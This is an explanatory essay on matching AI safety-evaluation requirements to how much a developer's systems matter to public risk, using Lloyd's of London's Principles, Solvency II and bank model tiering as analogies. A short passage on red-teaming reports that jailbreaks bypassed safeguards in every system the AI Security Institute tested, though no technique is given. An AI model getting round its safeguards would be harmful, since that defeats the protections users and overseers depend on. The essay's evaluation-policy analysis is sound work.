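# Matching AI Developers' Evaluation Requirements to the Materiality of Their Systems

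## What it means to match evaluation requirements to materiality

Materiality, a term from financial supervision, here means how much a developer's systems matter to public risk. Matching evaluation requirements to materiality means requiring more sophisticated testing from developers whose systems matter more. AI developers test their most advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, and governments have begun to make some of that testing compulsory. Since August 2025, the European Union has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate the systemic risks those models may pose, as Mougan, Morlock and colleagues explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). Other laws require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. A regulator with powers of this kind can set one testing requirement for every developer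 or vary the requirement with materiality.

### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. Companies also test commercial performance, and both kinds of test can measure the same ability. For example, skill at finding software flaws is useful for both patching software and attacking it.

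The simplest kind of safety evaluation is a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the language model Beam, uses only the 107 questions that need no images. Human experts scored 21.1% on those. A model that outscores them knows a good deal of practical virology, but the report treats the score as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

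An agent task comes closer to action because the evaluator gives the model tools and a goal and lets it work through many steps. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic because the model either has the flag at the end or does not. Longer tasks simulate a whole attack. In spring 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

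Unlike either of these tests, a human uplift study involves people, who stand in for those who might misuse the system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an association of AI companies, outlines one in biology. One group of participants has an advanced model, a control group has only web search, and both attempt specific steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results indicates how much risk the model adds beyond what people could already do. Such studies are slow, and they need careful design because the tasks must be harmless in themselves but still provide evidence about harm.

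To test a model's safeguards, specialists called red-teamers play the attacker and look for a jailbreak, a way to get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the institute's findings after two years of testing, reports that safeguards were improving but that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

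Evaluations of the same kind can differ greatly in sophistication. Mougan and colleagues look for four qualities: realism, sensitivity to changes in performance, a close connection to the risk in question, and sound measurement. They compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval points the model to the code that contains the planted flaws, which makes the test cheap but the task artificially easy. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and gives more statistically reliable results, but appears to cost the most. An easy test like HonestCyberEval is most useful when a model fails it, because success is only a weak sign of danger.

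Test results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made through prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. An evaluator can put a question set to a model once, with a plain prompt, or can refine the prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar questions, remove its safeguards and build software that lets it search the internet and check its own work. A low score from the plain prompt may only mean that the evaluator made little effort. The AI Security Institute uses all of these methods and still says it has a long way to go before it could claim to get the most out of a model that a well-motivated actor could. Elicitation can also make scores too high if evaluators tune the model on the same tasks they later score.

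### One requirement for two developers

Two hypothetical firms illustrate the problem with a uniform requirement. One is a frontier developer that sells access to a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The other has twelve employees and trains a small model to summarise leases.

Suppose the regulator requires automated question sets and simple agent tasks for both models. The lease model fails nearly all of them and needs no further testing, because a model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The frontier model passes nearly all of them, which gives the regulator good reason to look further, but nobody is required to do so.

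Suppose instead that it requires both developers to carry out expert red-teaming and a study of human uplift. These tests are sensible for the frontier model but wasted on the lease model. The AI Security Institute expects its light, automated tests to take a few days and its most intensive ones up to several weeks, and the small firm would spend those weeks confirming what it had learned in the first few days. A compromise doesn't help much, because a requirement set halfway is still too light for the frontier developer and too heavy for the firm with the leases.

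If the small firm trained its model on virology instead of leases, and the model outscored human experts, the firm could still have twelve employees and a modest budget. It would look as harmless as before by headcount, spending or computing power, so a requirement scaled to size would leave it with the light tests, whereas one scaled to capability would subject it to stricter ones. Scaling the requirement therefore solves the problem of the two firms only if the regulator chooses the right measure.

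The problem has become more urgent because cheap tests can now rule out danger in fewer systems. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, finds that models have far surpassed experts with doctorates on the institute's private question sets in chemistry and biology. It also finds that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. When a model does well on the cheap tests, only expensive ones can show how dangerous it is. Adequate evaluation therefore tends to cost more as capability rises, which makes it harder to justify requiring it of every developer.

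### What materiality measures

Materiality here means how much a developer's systems matter to the risk the regulator is responsible for limiting. This usage comes from supervisors of insurers and banks. For example, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, expects more sophisticated capabilities from underwriting businesses that are more material to it.

Bank supervisors apply the term "materiality" to the quantitative models that banks use to estimate things such as financial risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases a model's materiality on its exposure (how much its output influences the bank's decisions) and its purpose. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so AI regulators can use it only as a pattern.

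The guidance's distinction between materiality and inherent risk is worth keeping. Inherent risk arises from a model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. A simple, sound formula is highly material if it governs an enormous portfolio, while an intricate one may be immaterial if nobody relies on it. By analogy, an AI developer's materiality concerns what is at stake if things go wrong, however good its precautions are. A careful frontier developer is still highly material, and the regulator should take its care into account when assessing its practice.

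Accountants define materiality differently. Under the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS Practice Statement 2 Making Materiality Judgements*, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions that investors, lenders and other creditors make from a company's accounts. That test applies to information, and it protects those who provide the money. The loss of a large customer may be material in this sense without having any bearing on public safety, while the twelve-person firm's virology model might matter a great deal to a safety regulator even if it brings in almost no revenue.

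Regulators can estimate materiality in two broad ways. A size-based measure uses inputs or scale, such as revenue, users or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). A capability-based measure uses the system's ability to do things that could cause serious harm. Size is easier to establish, and a developer can calculate training compute before training begins. But compute is a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms become more efficient. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into tiers, would therefore let compute set a system's minimum tier but never its maximum. The AI Security Institute, which treated training compute as one way to select systems for testing, concedes that this method could miss others that pose risks.

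Capability is an awkward basis for deciding how much evaluation to require, because a regulator needs some evaluation results to judge it. A first round of light tests can provide these, as long as the tests don't miss dangerous models. The institute considers it an open scientific question how far results from light tests can substitute for those from intensive ones.

### Rules, principles and proportionality

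Once the regulator knows that it wants more from one developer than from another, it can write that demand as a rule or a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule because it forbids a specific behaviour, so drivers know in advance what they may do. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, which drivers have to interpret and the authorities have to judge whether they followed. For AI, a rule might require developers to test every frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release, while a principle might require only that such systems be safe and secure.

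Rules give developers more certainty than principles and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, and a regulator can use them before anyone knows exactly what good practice looks like. Most regimes mix the two. Principle-based oversight relies mainly on principles, so the regulator states the outcomes that firms must achieve and judges whether they do, instead of prescribing each step.

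A regulator can scale requirements to materiality by setting either rules or outcomes. American biosafety guidance sorts biological agents into levels by danger and sets containment rules for each, including where a laboratory should place its handwashing sinks. An AI regulator could likewise publish a list of compulsory tests for each band of materiality. Or it could follow Lloyd's approach and hold every developer to the same outcome, such as understanding the dangerous capabilities of its systems, but expect more sophisticated means of achieving it where materiality is higher.

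Both versions rest on proportionality, the idea that a burden should suit its aim, be no heavier than necessary and not be excessive for what it achieves. The lease firm's complaint about compulsory red-teaming is about proportionality. In EU law, proportionality is also a binding test of what a regulator may demand, but the general idea doesn't depend on a statute. It also makes a developer's size relevant for a reason unrelated to danger, because the same evaluation is a heavier burden for twelve people than for a company of thousands. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of a test relative to the provider's size and capacity. Revenue or headcount may therefore be a good guide to how much testing a developer can bear, even if it is a poor guide to how dangerous the developer's model is.

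### From materiality to a response

A scheme of this kind has five steps. Lloyd's operates one for insurers, but no published proposal appears to apply one to AI developers, so the version below is an illustration by analogy.

1. The regulator measures the developer's materiality, separately for each kind of risk where that makes sense. A model may be highly material to cybersecurity and barely material to biology.
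2. From the materiality it derives an expected level, the sophistication of evaluation practice that it expects of such a developer. A maturity matrix, which is a table describing what practice looks like at each level in each area, gives the levels their content.
3. It examines what the developer actually does and arrives at an assessed level.
4. It compares the two levels. The difference in any one area of practice is the gap.
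5. It responds to the gap. At Lloyd's, according to Lloyd's' *Frequently asked questions*, a firm below the expected level must describe the problem, the actions that will resolve it and the timescales. An AI regulator could ask for the same, or for outside testing in the meantime.

The frontier developer's model can exploit software flaws unaided, so its materiality in cybersecurity is high. The regulator therefore expects realistic agent tasks, thorough elicitation and expert red-teaming. On inspection, the regulator finds that the developer has only run automated question sets with standard prompts. This is a wide gap, and the developer must say how it will close it and by when. The lease firm runs the same question sets, which are enough at its level of materiality.

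The gap measures a developer's testing practice, not how dangerous its model is. A developer can close the gap completely and learn from the better tests that its model is more dangerous than anyone thought. Capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards or further tests become due, then determine what happens next.

An error in the first step also goes unnoticed in the other four. If the regulator measures materiality by size alone, it assigns the twelve-person virology firm the lowest expected level. The firm then meets that level with a few days of automated tests and shows no gap.

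## How Lloyd's of London sets an expected standard for each insurer

Lloyd's of London is an insurance marketplace, not a single insurance company. The insurers that trade there are syndicates, which are pools of capital that take on risks such as hurricanes, lost cargo or cyber attacks. A separate company, called a managing agent, employs the underwriters and runs the syndicate from day to day, and one agent may run several syndicates. If a syndicate's backers can't pay its claims, Lloyd's can draw on a central fund that the whole market pays into. Because the syndicates share this fund and the Lloyd's name, one badly run syndicate can lose the others money and damage their reputation. Lloyd's therefore supervises managing agents itself, in addition to the supervision by state regulators.

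Lloyd's used to hold agents to a set of Minimum Standards. According to ICSR, a consultancy that advises the agents, it has replaced them with an outcomes-based approach with 13 Principles. Lloyd's calls this principles-based oversight. In its answers to questions from the market, Lloyd's argues that a firm that ticks off a list of requirements may conclude that it has also achieved their purpose, when often it hasn't. It says boards should instead ask how far they have achieved the outcome, when they fell short and what they could have done differently.

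### Thirteen principles and four levels

Seven of the Principles concern the syndicate: underwriting profitability, catastrophe exposure, outwards reinsurance (the insurance a syndicate buys for itself), reserving (the money it sets aside for claims), capital, investments and liquidity. The other six concern the managing agent: claims management, customer outcomes, governance and risk management, regulation and financial crime, operational resilience, and culture. According to Lloyd's *Guidance for 2026 Principles Board Attestation* (2026), two syndicates under one agent can therefore have different expected levels for capital, but the agent has a single expected level for culture across all its syndicates. An AI regulator would similarly have to separate its expectations for a particular model from its expectations for the company behind it.

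Each Principle briefly states an outcome, and several sub-principles set out the key areas that support it. The maturity matrix has four levels: Foundational (for the least material syndicates), Intermediate, Established and Advanced (for the most material). In an earlier edition of *Principles for doing business at Lloyds*, Lloyd's described Foundational as a baseline that every syndicate should be able to meet, and denied that the new approach lowered standards.

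In a hypothetical example, a syndicate at Foundational level might estimate its hurricane losses with a licensed model, following the supplier's instructions. A syndicate at Advanced level might test the same model against its own claims history, adjust it where it fits poorly, and justify the adjustments to its board.

Lloyd's describes the contents of the matrix as indicators and examples, and says several times that they are not prescriptive. A syndicate can reach Established level in a way the matrix doesn't list, but someone then has to judge whether it is as good as the listed ways.

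Lloyd's also deliberately left some levels out of the matrix. Investments have no Intermediate level, so an agent can't select one. For some sub-principles, Lloyd's sees no tangible difference between what its least and most material syndicates should do, so it gives guidance only at Foundational level, which applies to everyone. A syndicate with an expected level of Advanced must still confirm that it is Advanced in these areas. A reader comparing two firms' ratings could easily miss that such a rating reflects only the syndicate's materiality, not its practice.

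### How a metric becomes an expected level

Lloyd's sets the expected level for each Principle from a different published metric or set of metrics. For underwriting profitability, the metric is gross written premium, the total a syndicate charges for its policies before paying for its own reinsurance. The figure comes from the syndicate's business forecast for the current year. *Materiality metrics & thresholds* (2023) gave the following thresholds, which Lloyd's kept in the November 2024 edition.

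| Gross written premium | Expected level for underwriting |
|---|---|
| Below £100m | Foundational |
| £100m to just under £500m | Intermediate |
| £500m to £1bn | Established |
| Above £1bn | Advanced |

Suppose a syndicate plans to write £600m of premium and has a capital requirement of £600m. On the November 2024 thresholds, its expected level is Established for underwriting and Advanced for capital. The levels differ because Lloyd's has separate thresholds for each Principle. For liquidity, the expected level is Foundational for every syndicate.

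This syndicate's expected levels are high in some areas and low in others, with no overall level, so its managing agent can see where to focus. A supervisor that gave each firm a single grade for materiality would have to ask this syndicate for either too much on liquidity or too little on capital.

Premium measures a syndicate's size, but it can misstate risk because it is the price of cover multiplied by the amount sold. It rises when prices rise, even if the syndicate insures nothing more. A syndicate that cuts prices to win customers can take on more risk while its premium stays the same, so its expected level on this metric won't change.

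A syndicate's capital requirement usually grows with the amount of business it writes, but it also depends on how severe its losses could be. Of two syndicates with the same premium, the one with the more volatile business will normally need more capital.

Other metrics measure risk more directly. For catastrophe exposure, Lloyd's sorts syndicates into quartiles. It also uses tail ratios, which indicate how heavy losses could be in extreme cases, and the share of business in high-risk territories. That share doesn't depend on size. A managing agent whose only syndicate writes £50m of premium could place most of it in high-risk territories. It would then face a Foundational expectation for underwriting, but a higher one wherever Lloyd's uses that share as the metric. Lloyd's can therefore use the share to identify the insurance counterpart of the twelve-person virology firm.

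Quartiles compare syndicates with one another. If every syndicate doubled its catastrophe exposure, the ranking would stay the same, and so would every expected level, unless Lloyd's had fixed the boundaries in money. With a fixed threshold, every syndicate could grow past £500m of premium, and Lloyd's would then expect Established underwriting from all of them. The better choice depends on whether the supervisor worries more about the worst firms in the market or about the market as a whole.

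Lloyd's has continued to revise the catastrophe metrics. In its *EMWG* note (2025), the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents managing agents, recorded that Lloyd's had updated its framework for natural catastrophe materiality, with changes due in October 2025, and was reviewing the metrics for other catastrophes. Lloyd's also introduced a new data return on non-natural catastrophe materiality in its reporting instructions for the 2026 planning round. The catastrophe thresholds of November 2024 may therefore be out of date. The premium thresholds stayed the same from one edition to the next, perhaps because premium can be counted, whereas the losses from a cyber catastrophe that hasn't happened yet have to be modelled.

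In exceptional circumstances, Lloyd's may override the level set by the metrics if the data do not adequately capture a particular syndicate's risk. Another invented but plausible example is a syndicate that writes £80m of premium in a new kind of insurance with no claims history. Its premium makes it Foundational, but a supervisor who understood the business might want Established. The wording of the power would also let Lloyd's lower a level. An override is only useful if somebody notices that the metric is wrong, and Lloyd's has oversight teams for each Principle that deal with the same firms year after year.

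Lloyd's recalculates materiality as new data come in, which for many metrics is every quarter, but it expects most syndicates to stay at the same level. It tells them their expected levels in its annual oversight letter in December and again in May or June, before they submit their business plans. A syndicate whose premium grows from £490m to £510m crosses a threshold without changing much, and Lloyd's gives it time to show that it meets the higher level. The time allowed depends on the Principle and the oversight team's judgement. An agent that thinks its expected level is wrong can raise this with its contact at Lloyd's, who will bring in the relevant team.

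New syndicates have no track record to measure. Lloyd's assesses most of them against all the Principles before they start, but may mark some Principles as not applicable until the syndicate has built up the relevant operations.

### The annual attestation

Once a year, the board of each managing agent tells Lloyd's how mature it believes its practice is. The board may not leave this assessment to its compliance department. Lloyd's sends the agent a template that shows the expected level for each Principle. The agent enters the level it thinks it has reached for the Principle and each sub-principle, and adds a short commentary. Lloyd's wants the commentary to give some context, explain why the agent is satisfied with its rating and include an example of the outcome it has achieved, rather than list procedures at length.

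The agent doesn't have to send documents with the attestation. Lloyd's says it can usually rate a syndicate from the attestation, the data it already has and what its teams know, but may ask for evidence when it disagrees or carries out one of its occasional reviews. This keeps the process light, but it also means Lloyd's takes a good deal on trust in areas where its routine data are thin. Culture is the most likely example.

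An agent that falls short of the expected level chooses whichever lower level fits, and its commentary must include a plan for closing the gap. The lowest level is Below Foundational, for practice that doesn't reach the baseline. For the £600m syndicate, the board might decide that its work on capital is only Established where Lloyd's expects Advanced. It would enter Established and explain, for example, that it plans to have its capital model independently tested within nine months.

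The agent may also claim a level above the expected one, but it gains nothing by doing so, either in its category or elsewhere. Lloyd's may not accept the claim, because it collects less information about less material syndicates and so may be unable to confirm that one of them is Advanced. A higher claim is mainly useful for preparing for growth, since a syndicate about to merge can show in advance that it is ready for the level expected of the larger firm.

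This rule is consistent with proportionality, because a scheme that rewarded Advanced practice everywhere would push small syndicates to buy capabilities they don't need. But a firm whose expected level is too low has no reason within the scheme to exceed it. Although Lloyd's can correct the level with an override, the firm has little incentive to point out the mistake.

When Lloyd's and the agent disagree about the level reached, Lloyd's keeps both views on file but uses its own to determine the syndicate's category and to make every other oversight decision. The self-assessment still informs the rating, and it also makes directors commit themselves in writing. A board that has attested to Established reserving is in a poor position if the reserves later prove inadequate.

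### From a gap to a category

Lloyd's rates each syndicate against what it expects for each Principle, as Meets Expectations, Marginally Below Expectations, Below Expectations or Well Below Expectations. Neither its attestation guidance nor its answers to questions give a formula for converting the number of levels a syndicate falls short into a rating. Lloyd's teams weigh the data, the attestation and their own knowledge, and they can change a rating during the year as new information arrives. A syndicate one level short on catastrophe exposure might be rated Marginally Below Expectations or Below Expectations, depending on how serious Lloyd's thinks the shortfall is.

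Lloyd's then uses the ratings across all the Principles to place each syndicate in one of five categories: Outperforming, Good, Moderate, Underperforming or Unacceptable. Lloyd's instead classes new syndicates as New for their first three years.

Some Principles count for more than others. These are the "hurdles", and a syndicate's lowest hurdle rating caps its overall category, so excellent underwriting can't make up for poor reserving. The original four hurdles were underwriting profitability, reserving, governance and culture. Claims management became the fifth in January 2026, after a trial year (Insurance Times, 2026). A rating of Marginally Below on any hurdle limits the syndicate to Moderate, Below limits it to Underperforming, and Well Below makes it Unacceptable.

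To be rated Outperforming, a syndicate must meet expectations on every Principle, including those that are not hurdles, and must have earned sustained profits above the market's. Lloyd's sets the profit test each year. A syndicate that meets every expectation but earns ordinary profits is presumably rated Good.

Suppose the board of the £600m syndicate attests that its underwriting is Established, the level Lloyd's expects of it. Lloyd's judges the same underwriting to be closer to Intermediate and rates it Below Expectations. Because underwriting is a hurdle, the syndicate can be rated no higher than Underperforming overall, even if it meets expectations on the other twelve Principles. If the shortfall were in capital instead, the syndicate could not be rated Outperforming, but it would not be capped at Underperforming, because capital is not a hurdle.

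Lloyd's rates three of the five hurdles (claims management, governance and culture) once for each managing agent, not separately for each syndicate. A poor rating for culture therefore caps the rating of every syndicate the agent runs, including those with nothing else wrong. This gives an agent with several syndicates a strong reason to fix problems in its own management. It may also seem harsh on investors who backed a well-run syndicate.

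Lloyd's rates each syndicate against the level expected of it, so the category shows whether a syndicate's methods are adequate for the stakes, not how good they are compared with other syndicates' methods. A £60m syndicate with simple but sufficient methods can be rated Good while a £2bn syndicate with much more elaborate ones is rated Underperforming.

### What follows from a low category

Lloyd's has unusually strong influence over its syndicates because it reviews each one's business plan and capital every year. How closely it looks depends partly on the syndicate's category. In its June 2023 message to the market, Lloyd's (2023) promised Outperforming syndicates a "de-minimis" review of their plans for 2024. For at least some of the lower categories, reviewers would concentrate on material issues and review the rest lightly. Where a particular weakness has lowered a syndicate's category,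 Lloyd's focuses its review on that weakness and its likely effect on underwriting and capital.

A weak syndicate can expect additional oversight during the year and may face limits on what it can insure. In *New Lloyd's claims hurdle turns service into a market differentiator*, published by Insurance Business, Katie Lamb of the claims handler Gallagher Bassett lists such limits among the possible consequences of failing the new claims hurdle. She also expects high performers to receive stronger maturity ratings. That is hard to reconcile with the attestation guidance, under which a syndicate gains nothing from exceeding the expected level. A good reputation for paying claims still has commercial value, regardless of what Lloyd's does.

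The claims hurdle has already changed relations inside firms. Marie Hill, who heads claims at the insurer Brit, told Insurance Times that claims teams now have more influence because they can affect whether Lloyd's approves a business plan. Ross Macpherson of QuestGates said that managing agents were more often auditing the outside firms that handle their claims and were asking for more management information. Lloyd's prompted these changes by moving one Principle into the group that can cap a category, without adding a rule about how to handle a claim.

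Lloyd's does not publish syndicates' categories because it considers them commercially sensitive, but it expects a syndicate that is up for sale to tell the buyer its category. Public embarrassment therefore plays little part in enforcement.

### Evidence and criticism

The same secrecy makes the scheme hard to evaluate. Outsiders can't check whether syndicates in the lower categories went on to suffer worse losses than the others, or whether those that closed their gaps improved. Lloyd's could check both using its own records.

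Lloyd's publishes its market results, which have been good. Its annual report for 2024 gives an underwriting profit of £5.3bn, down from £5.9bn in 2023. The underlying combined ratio, which is the share of premium spent on claims and expenses excluding major losses, improved from 80.5% to 79.1%. Little of this can safely be credited to the Principles, because insurance prices and the weather also affect the results, and there is no comparable market without the scheme. The Principles on catastrophes and capital are meant for rare disasters, and two profitable years are weak evidence of how syndicates would cope with one.

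The state supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has shown some confidence in the scheme. David Sansom, chief risk officer of Lloyd's, said in a statement published by Actuarial Post that the PRA intended to lower the impact category of a number of managing agents, which would reduce the intensity of its own supervision. Sansom attributed the decision to the unique nature of Lloyd's and the evolution of its oversight framework. The PRA has its own information and its own reasons for caution, so its willingness to supervise less closely is some evidence in the scheme's favor. But the account comes from Lloyd's, and the PRA can reduce its supervision of a firm without having measured any improvement in it.

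Practitioners complain mostly that the requirements are vague and that compliance is hard to prove. Hill welcomed the claims hurdle but said that what "good" looks like was still very much undetermined. She was speaking after a full trial year, about work that insurers have done for centuries. She added that it had been harder than many in the market expected to prove that outside claims handlers met the requirements. An agent need not attach documents to its attestation, but its board must still satisfy itself that the requirements are met before it signs, and that takes evidence from every contractor in the chain.

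The choice of measure is also a problem here. Lloyd's wants better service as measured by net promoter scores (a survey measure of whether customers would recommend a firm) and by brokers' rankings. Hill pointed out that customer feedback is difficult to collect at Lloyd's, where several syndicates often share one policy. She also said that complaint figures draw disproportionate attention to small classes of business with few claims. If a class has ten claims in a year, one complaint puts its complaint rate at 10%. A supervisor that doesn't allow for chance in such figures will spend its time on the firms that matter least, which is the opposite of what a materiality scheme is meant to achieve.

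Complaints about cost are harder to attribute to the Principles. In the Lloyd's Market Association's *quarterly updates*, members of its finance committee discussed the indirect costs of operating at Lloyd's and pointed to fragmentation and repetition. In *LMA advocates for Lloyd's to set benchmark in regulatory competitiveness* (2024), the association credited the market with significant progress on the burden of financial reporting and called for a lot more. Both concern reporting to Lloyd's more broadly. The Principles do add a cost, because firms need data to demonstrate outcomes, and ICSR strongly advises managing agents to check that their data systems are fit for the new oversight.

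Some uncertainty about what a Principle requires seems to remain even after the market has had years to get used to it. Governance was one of the original Principles, and the Lloyd's Market Association reports that its committee of chief risk officers is still working with Lloyd's on how it operates in practice.

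## How other insurance and bank supervisors scale their expectations

Lloyd's supervises a single market, and its teams know the firms well enough to override a misleading metric. Other supervisors have less of this knowledge to rely on. EU insurance law has to work in 27 countries, each with its own supervisor, and a large bank may run hundreds of quantitative models, far too many for a supervisor to grade one by one. These supervisors have had to decide what to measure and how much of the measuring to leave to the firms.

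### Solvency II and the small, simple insurer

Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers since 2016, requires national supervisors to apply it in proportion to the "nature, scale and complexity" of the risks in an insurer's business. Nature means the kind of risk, such as broken windows, where a claim takes weeks to settle, or asbestos poisoning, where a claim may arrive decades after the insurer sold the policy. Scale means how much of the risk the insurer carries, and complexity means how hard it is to estimate and manage. All three describe the risks, not the company, so a small insurer with complex risks is not automatically entitled to lighter treatment.

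In practice, the three words left supervisors to decide for themselves which insurers deserved relief. EIOPA (2025), the EU authority that coordinates them, refers to concerns that proportionality had been limited and inconsistent in the first years of Solvency II. The inconsistency added to small insurers' paperwork and, according to Chambers' *Proportionality on Paper*, also drew supervisors' attention away from firms with more significant risks.

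Directive (EU) 2025/2 defines a class of "small and non-complex undertakings". To qualify, a non-life insurer must collect no more than €100m in premium a year, and a life insurer must hold no more than €1bn in technical provisions, the money set aside for future claims. The non-life insurer must also have avoided an underwriting loss on average over three years, and it may earn at most 30% of its premium from a list of harder classes that includes ships, aircraft and credit insurance. Further conditions limit business abroad, unusual investments and the risks an insurer takes on from other insurers. An insurer must meet the criteria for two consecutive financial years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EIOPA publishes technical specification for small and non-complex undertakings and groups criteria* (2026).

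Two hypothetical insurers each collect €60m a year in premiums. One covers homes in its own country at a modest profit and qualifies for relief. The other covers cargo ships and doesn't qualify, however few people it employs, because it exceeds the 30% limit. The directive thus sets a maximum size and then excludes small firms whose business is unusually risky. A similar scheme for AI developers would grant relief to the firm that summarises leases but not to the twelve-person virology firm.

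An insurer joins the class by notifying its supervisor, which the European Parliament describes as a simple procedure. A large insurer can't join even if its business is plain. The directive also opens the relief to insurers outside the class, but only under certain conditions, as Franzky, Broens and van der Laan (2025) note in *The proportionality framework under Solvency II*. A larger insurer has to make a case for relief that a small one can claim by meeting published criteria.

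Small and non-complex insurers may carry out their own risk and solvency assessment every two years, rather than yearly as other insurers do. One person may run several of the control functions that larger insurers must keep separate. DLA Piper's *Small and non-complex undertakings* (2025) also describes simpler sustainability reporting. These insurers must still hold capital against their risks, but the rules for how they organise and document their work are lighter. An AI regulator would have room to be lenient with a small developer in roughly the same areas.

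Many of the beneficiaries will be captives, insurers that companies own to cover their own risks. FERMA, a federation of European risk managers, expects most EU captives to qualify, according to Captive International's *Captive insurers in EU to benefit from new Solvency II Directive* (2024). That seems sensible because a captive mostly owes money to its parent company, so its failure would hurt few outsiders.

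The new regime applies from 30 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update*, so nobody yet knows whether supervisors will spend the time they save on riskier firms. The two-year rule is a cautious way to grant relief, because an insurer can't qualify on the basis of a single year. The same rule would be a poor way to impose duties on AI developers, because a developer's next model can be far more capable than its last, and two years is a long time to wait before stricter requirements apply.

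### How banks tier their models

Bank supervisors apply proportionality to firms and also to individual quantitative models, such as one that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. A bank can lose money because a model is wrong, or because somebody uses a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued SR 11-7, guidance that covers both risks. Its central idea was "effective challenge", in which competent people who did not build the model examine it and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. In this formal examination, called validation, they check the theory behind the model, compare its estimates with actual outcomes and monitor it in use.

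The Bank of England asks banks to sort their models into tiers, because validation takes skilled people and a bank can't give every model the same attention. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. A model's tier depends on its materiality and complexity. Materiality covers quantities such as the money or the number of customers the model affects, and how much the model's purpose matters to the bank's decisions and solvency. Complexity covers the data, the method and how the model is built into the bank's systems. For machine learning, the bank also considers how hard the model is to explain and how easily bias could enter it.

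Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The guideline applies to both banks and insurers and expressly covers AI. Each institution rates the risk of every model using quantitative factors, such as the size and growth of the portfolio the model covers, and qualitative factors, such as its purpose, complexity, data reliability and effect on customers. Autonomy is also a factor, so a model that acts without a person's approval can receive a higher rating than one that only advises.

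Neither supervisor prescribes a scoring table. The one below is invented, but it is typical of what a bank might draw up.

| | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High materiality | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Medium materiality | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Low materiality | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

Suppose that the bank has £20bn of loans and uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans to small businesses.

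1. The bank measures materiality. The model covers £4bn of lending, a fifth of the total, and approves loans of up to £50,000 with no human involved. The bank's policy treats anything above a tenth of its lending as high.
2. It assesses complexity. The model combines 300 inputs through thousands of small decision trees, and some of the inputs come from a data vendor whose methods the bank can't fully check. That is high too.
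3. It reads the tier from the table, which gives Tier 1.
4. It applies the controls for that tier. At this bank, Tier 1 means full independent validation before the model goes live, a repeat every year and monthly monitoring. Tier 3 would mean a short check every three years.
5. The validators test the model on loans that its builders never used, and find that it misjudges businesses less than two years old. Until the builders fix this, the bank sends applications from young businesses to a loan officer.

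If the bank replaced the model with a ten-question scorecard, materiality would stay high but complexity would fall, so the scorecard would be in Tier 2. If the bank kept the complex model but used it only to choose which businesses receive a brochure, the model would drop to Tier 3, because little depends on that choice.

That last case is a problem for applying tiering to AI developers. A bank knows what it uses a model for, and the use largely determines the stakes. The developer of a general-purpose model can't judge materiality by one intended use, because its customers may use the model to draft brochures or to attack a power company. A regulator of developers would instead have to assess how much harm people with access to the model could do with it, which is close to measuring the model's capability.

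The bank also tiers its own models, whereas Lloyd's sets the level expected of each managing agent. A lower tier means cheaper validation and an earlier launch, so the team that built the model has a reason to understate its importance. To counter this, SS1/23 has people independent of the builders reassess the tier. The Reserve Bank of India leaves even more to the firms. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, it has declined to prescribe tiering matrices or uniform validation standards, and it lets lenders use a model before validation in exceptional circumstances, subject to controls and approvals. In return, boards are accountable for the models, including those bought from outside.

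In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the guidance that rates materiality by exposure and purpose. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It would therefore cover the model that decides on business loans, but not a chatbot that a bank builds on a large language model. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies intend to request information about generative and agentic AI. Until they act on it, the guidance does not cover the most capable systems in a bank.

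The agencies expect their guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn in assets. They use size to decide which banks should pay close attention, and materiality to decide which of those banks' models need the most work. Size is a practical way to select banks because their assets are public, unlike the importance of their individual models. But it can miss a small bank whose whole business depends on one complex model.

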